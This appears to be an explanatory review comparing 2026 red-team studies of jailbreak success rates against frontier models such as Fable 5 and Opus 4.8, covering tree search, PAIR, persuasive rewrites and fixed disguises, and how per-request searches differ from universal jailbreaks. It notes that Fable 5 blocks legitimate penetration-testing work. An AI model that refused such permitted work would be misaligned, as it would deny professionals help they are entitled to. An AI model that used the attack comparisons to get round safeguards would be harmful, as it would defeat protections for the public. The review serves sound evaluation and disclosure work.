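Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, such as PAIR, and attacks that use the target's internals, such as GCG. They considered such searches affordable for a handful of prompts but far too expensive for their full set. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran searches of this kind on Anthropic's models, with an attacker model writing the prompts.

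The June 2026 version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. The strongest search succeeded on 11.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5. An attack counted as a success if a majority of three judge models confirmed it, but one judge confirmed 99 to 100% of the answers it was given, so a single vote from either of the others was enough.

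Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the revised version, replaced the panel with five judges from different companies and required four of them to agree. This version also adds Fable 5.1:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not completed |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
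| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Not run |

The PAIR figures cover only part of the request set. Franco abandoned the PAIR run on Fable 5.1 because of its cost, so searching separately for each prompt can be too expensive for black-box testers as well. The tree search had three rounds instead of the ten that Mehrotra and colleagues allowed. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round.

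Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. A single persuasive rewrite with no feedback worked almost as often against it as the tree search, and 18 times as often as it had against Fable 5. Part of that increase may be because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which he hasn't rerun on Fable 5. But a stronger attacker can't be the whole explanation, because the tree search's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic fixed one weakness while another grew.

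Fable 5 did best however many judges had to agree. Of the other two, Opus 4.8 had the higher rate if one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 did if three or more were needed.

Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time with Fable 5 and 10.1% with Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes mostly from declining to answer, but an empty reply is still a failed attack. Comparing only the answered prompts may also be unfair to Fable 5, because whatever produced the empty replies could have removed the clumsier prompts and left the better ones.

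### Why Fable 5 can pass one test and fail part of another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its test, yet AI4I's tree search got harmful answers to 393 requests. These results are compatible because a universal jailbreak has to work across many requests, while a tree search can try different prompts for each one. Suppose each prompt has an independent 1% chance of working on any given request. No single prompt would work on anywhere near three quarters of the requests, but if an attacker wrote 24 separate prompts for each request, about 21% of the requests would have at least one that worked.

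Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. AI4I tried fixed disguises 46,956 times on each of the two older models and succeeded 17 times on Fable 5 and 80 times on Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues likewise found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI tested variants that combined several building blocks, and many worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those results contradict Franco, who takes the low success rates on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as strong evidence that disguising a request no longer works against frontier models in general.

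The choice of subject also affects the results. FAR.AI tested areas in which developers have put the most effort into safeguards, while AI4I's requests ranged from copyright to harassment. With Fable 5, tree search succeeded on 4 of roughly 730 cybersecurity requests, and persuasion on none. The model's weakest subject was misinformation, where the two attacks together succeeded 21.7% of the time. We can't tell from either study how often a separate search for each request would succeed against Fable 5's chemical and biological safeguards, where a single success could do the most harm.

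The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks has already mattered outside research. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Anthropic had argued that a narrow jailbreak of a kind that affects every deployed model was no reason to recall Fable 5. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after the model returned, so its result doesn't describe the version the government restricted.

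A count of universal jailbreaks also doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. A cost per universal jailbreak covers scope and some of the ease of use.

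### Newer models and outside access

All four of the models in FAR.AI's July comparison are from before the autumn releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for newer ones, measured as the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. Its attacks include both single prompts and longer conversations:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
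| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 with Gemini 4 Neon. But real attempts aren't independent, and one success isn't a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices and don't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

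Stricter filters can improve all these scores while making a model less useful. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development, although security professionals do both legitimately, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that measures whether models answer harmless requests as well as whether they refuse harmful ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new adversarial test.

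Developers run their own automated attacks. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new rounds with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI also reports external jailbreak testing and concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some outside testers work more closely with developers than ordinary customers do. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute red-teams OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in an ongoing project not tied to any one launch. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, possibly including some that it ranks. Its head, Gleave, and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even this relationship brings uneven results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Developers listen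 to FAR.AI's findings, but they dispute the severity of those findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.
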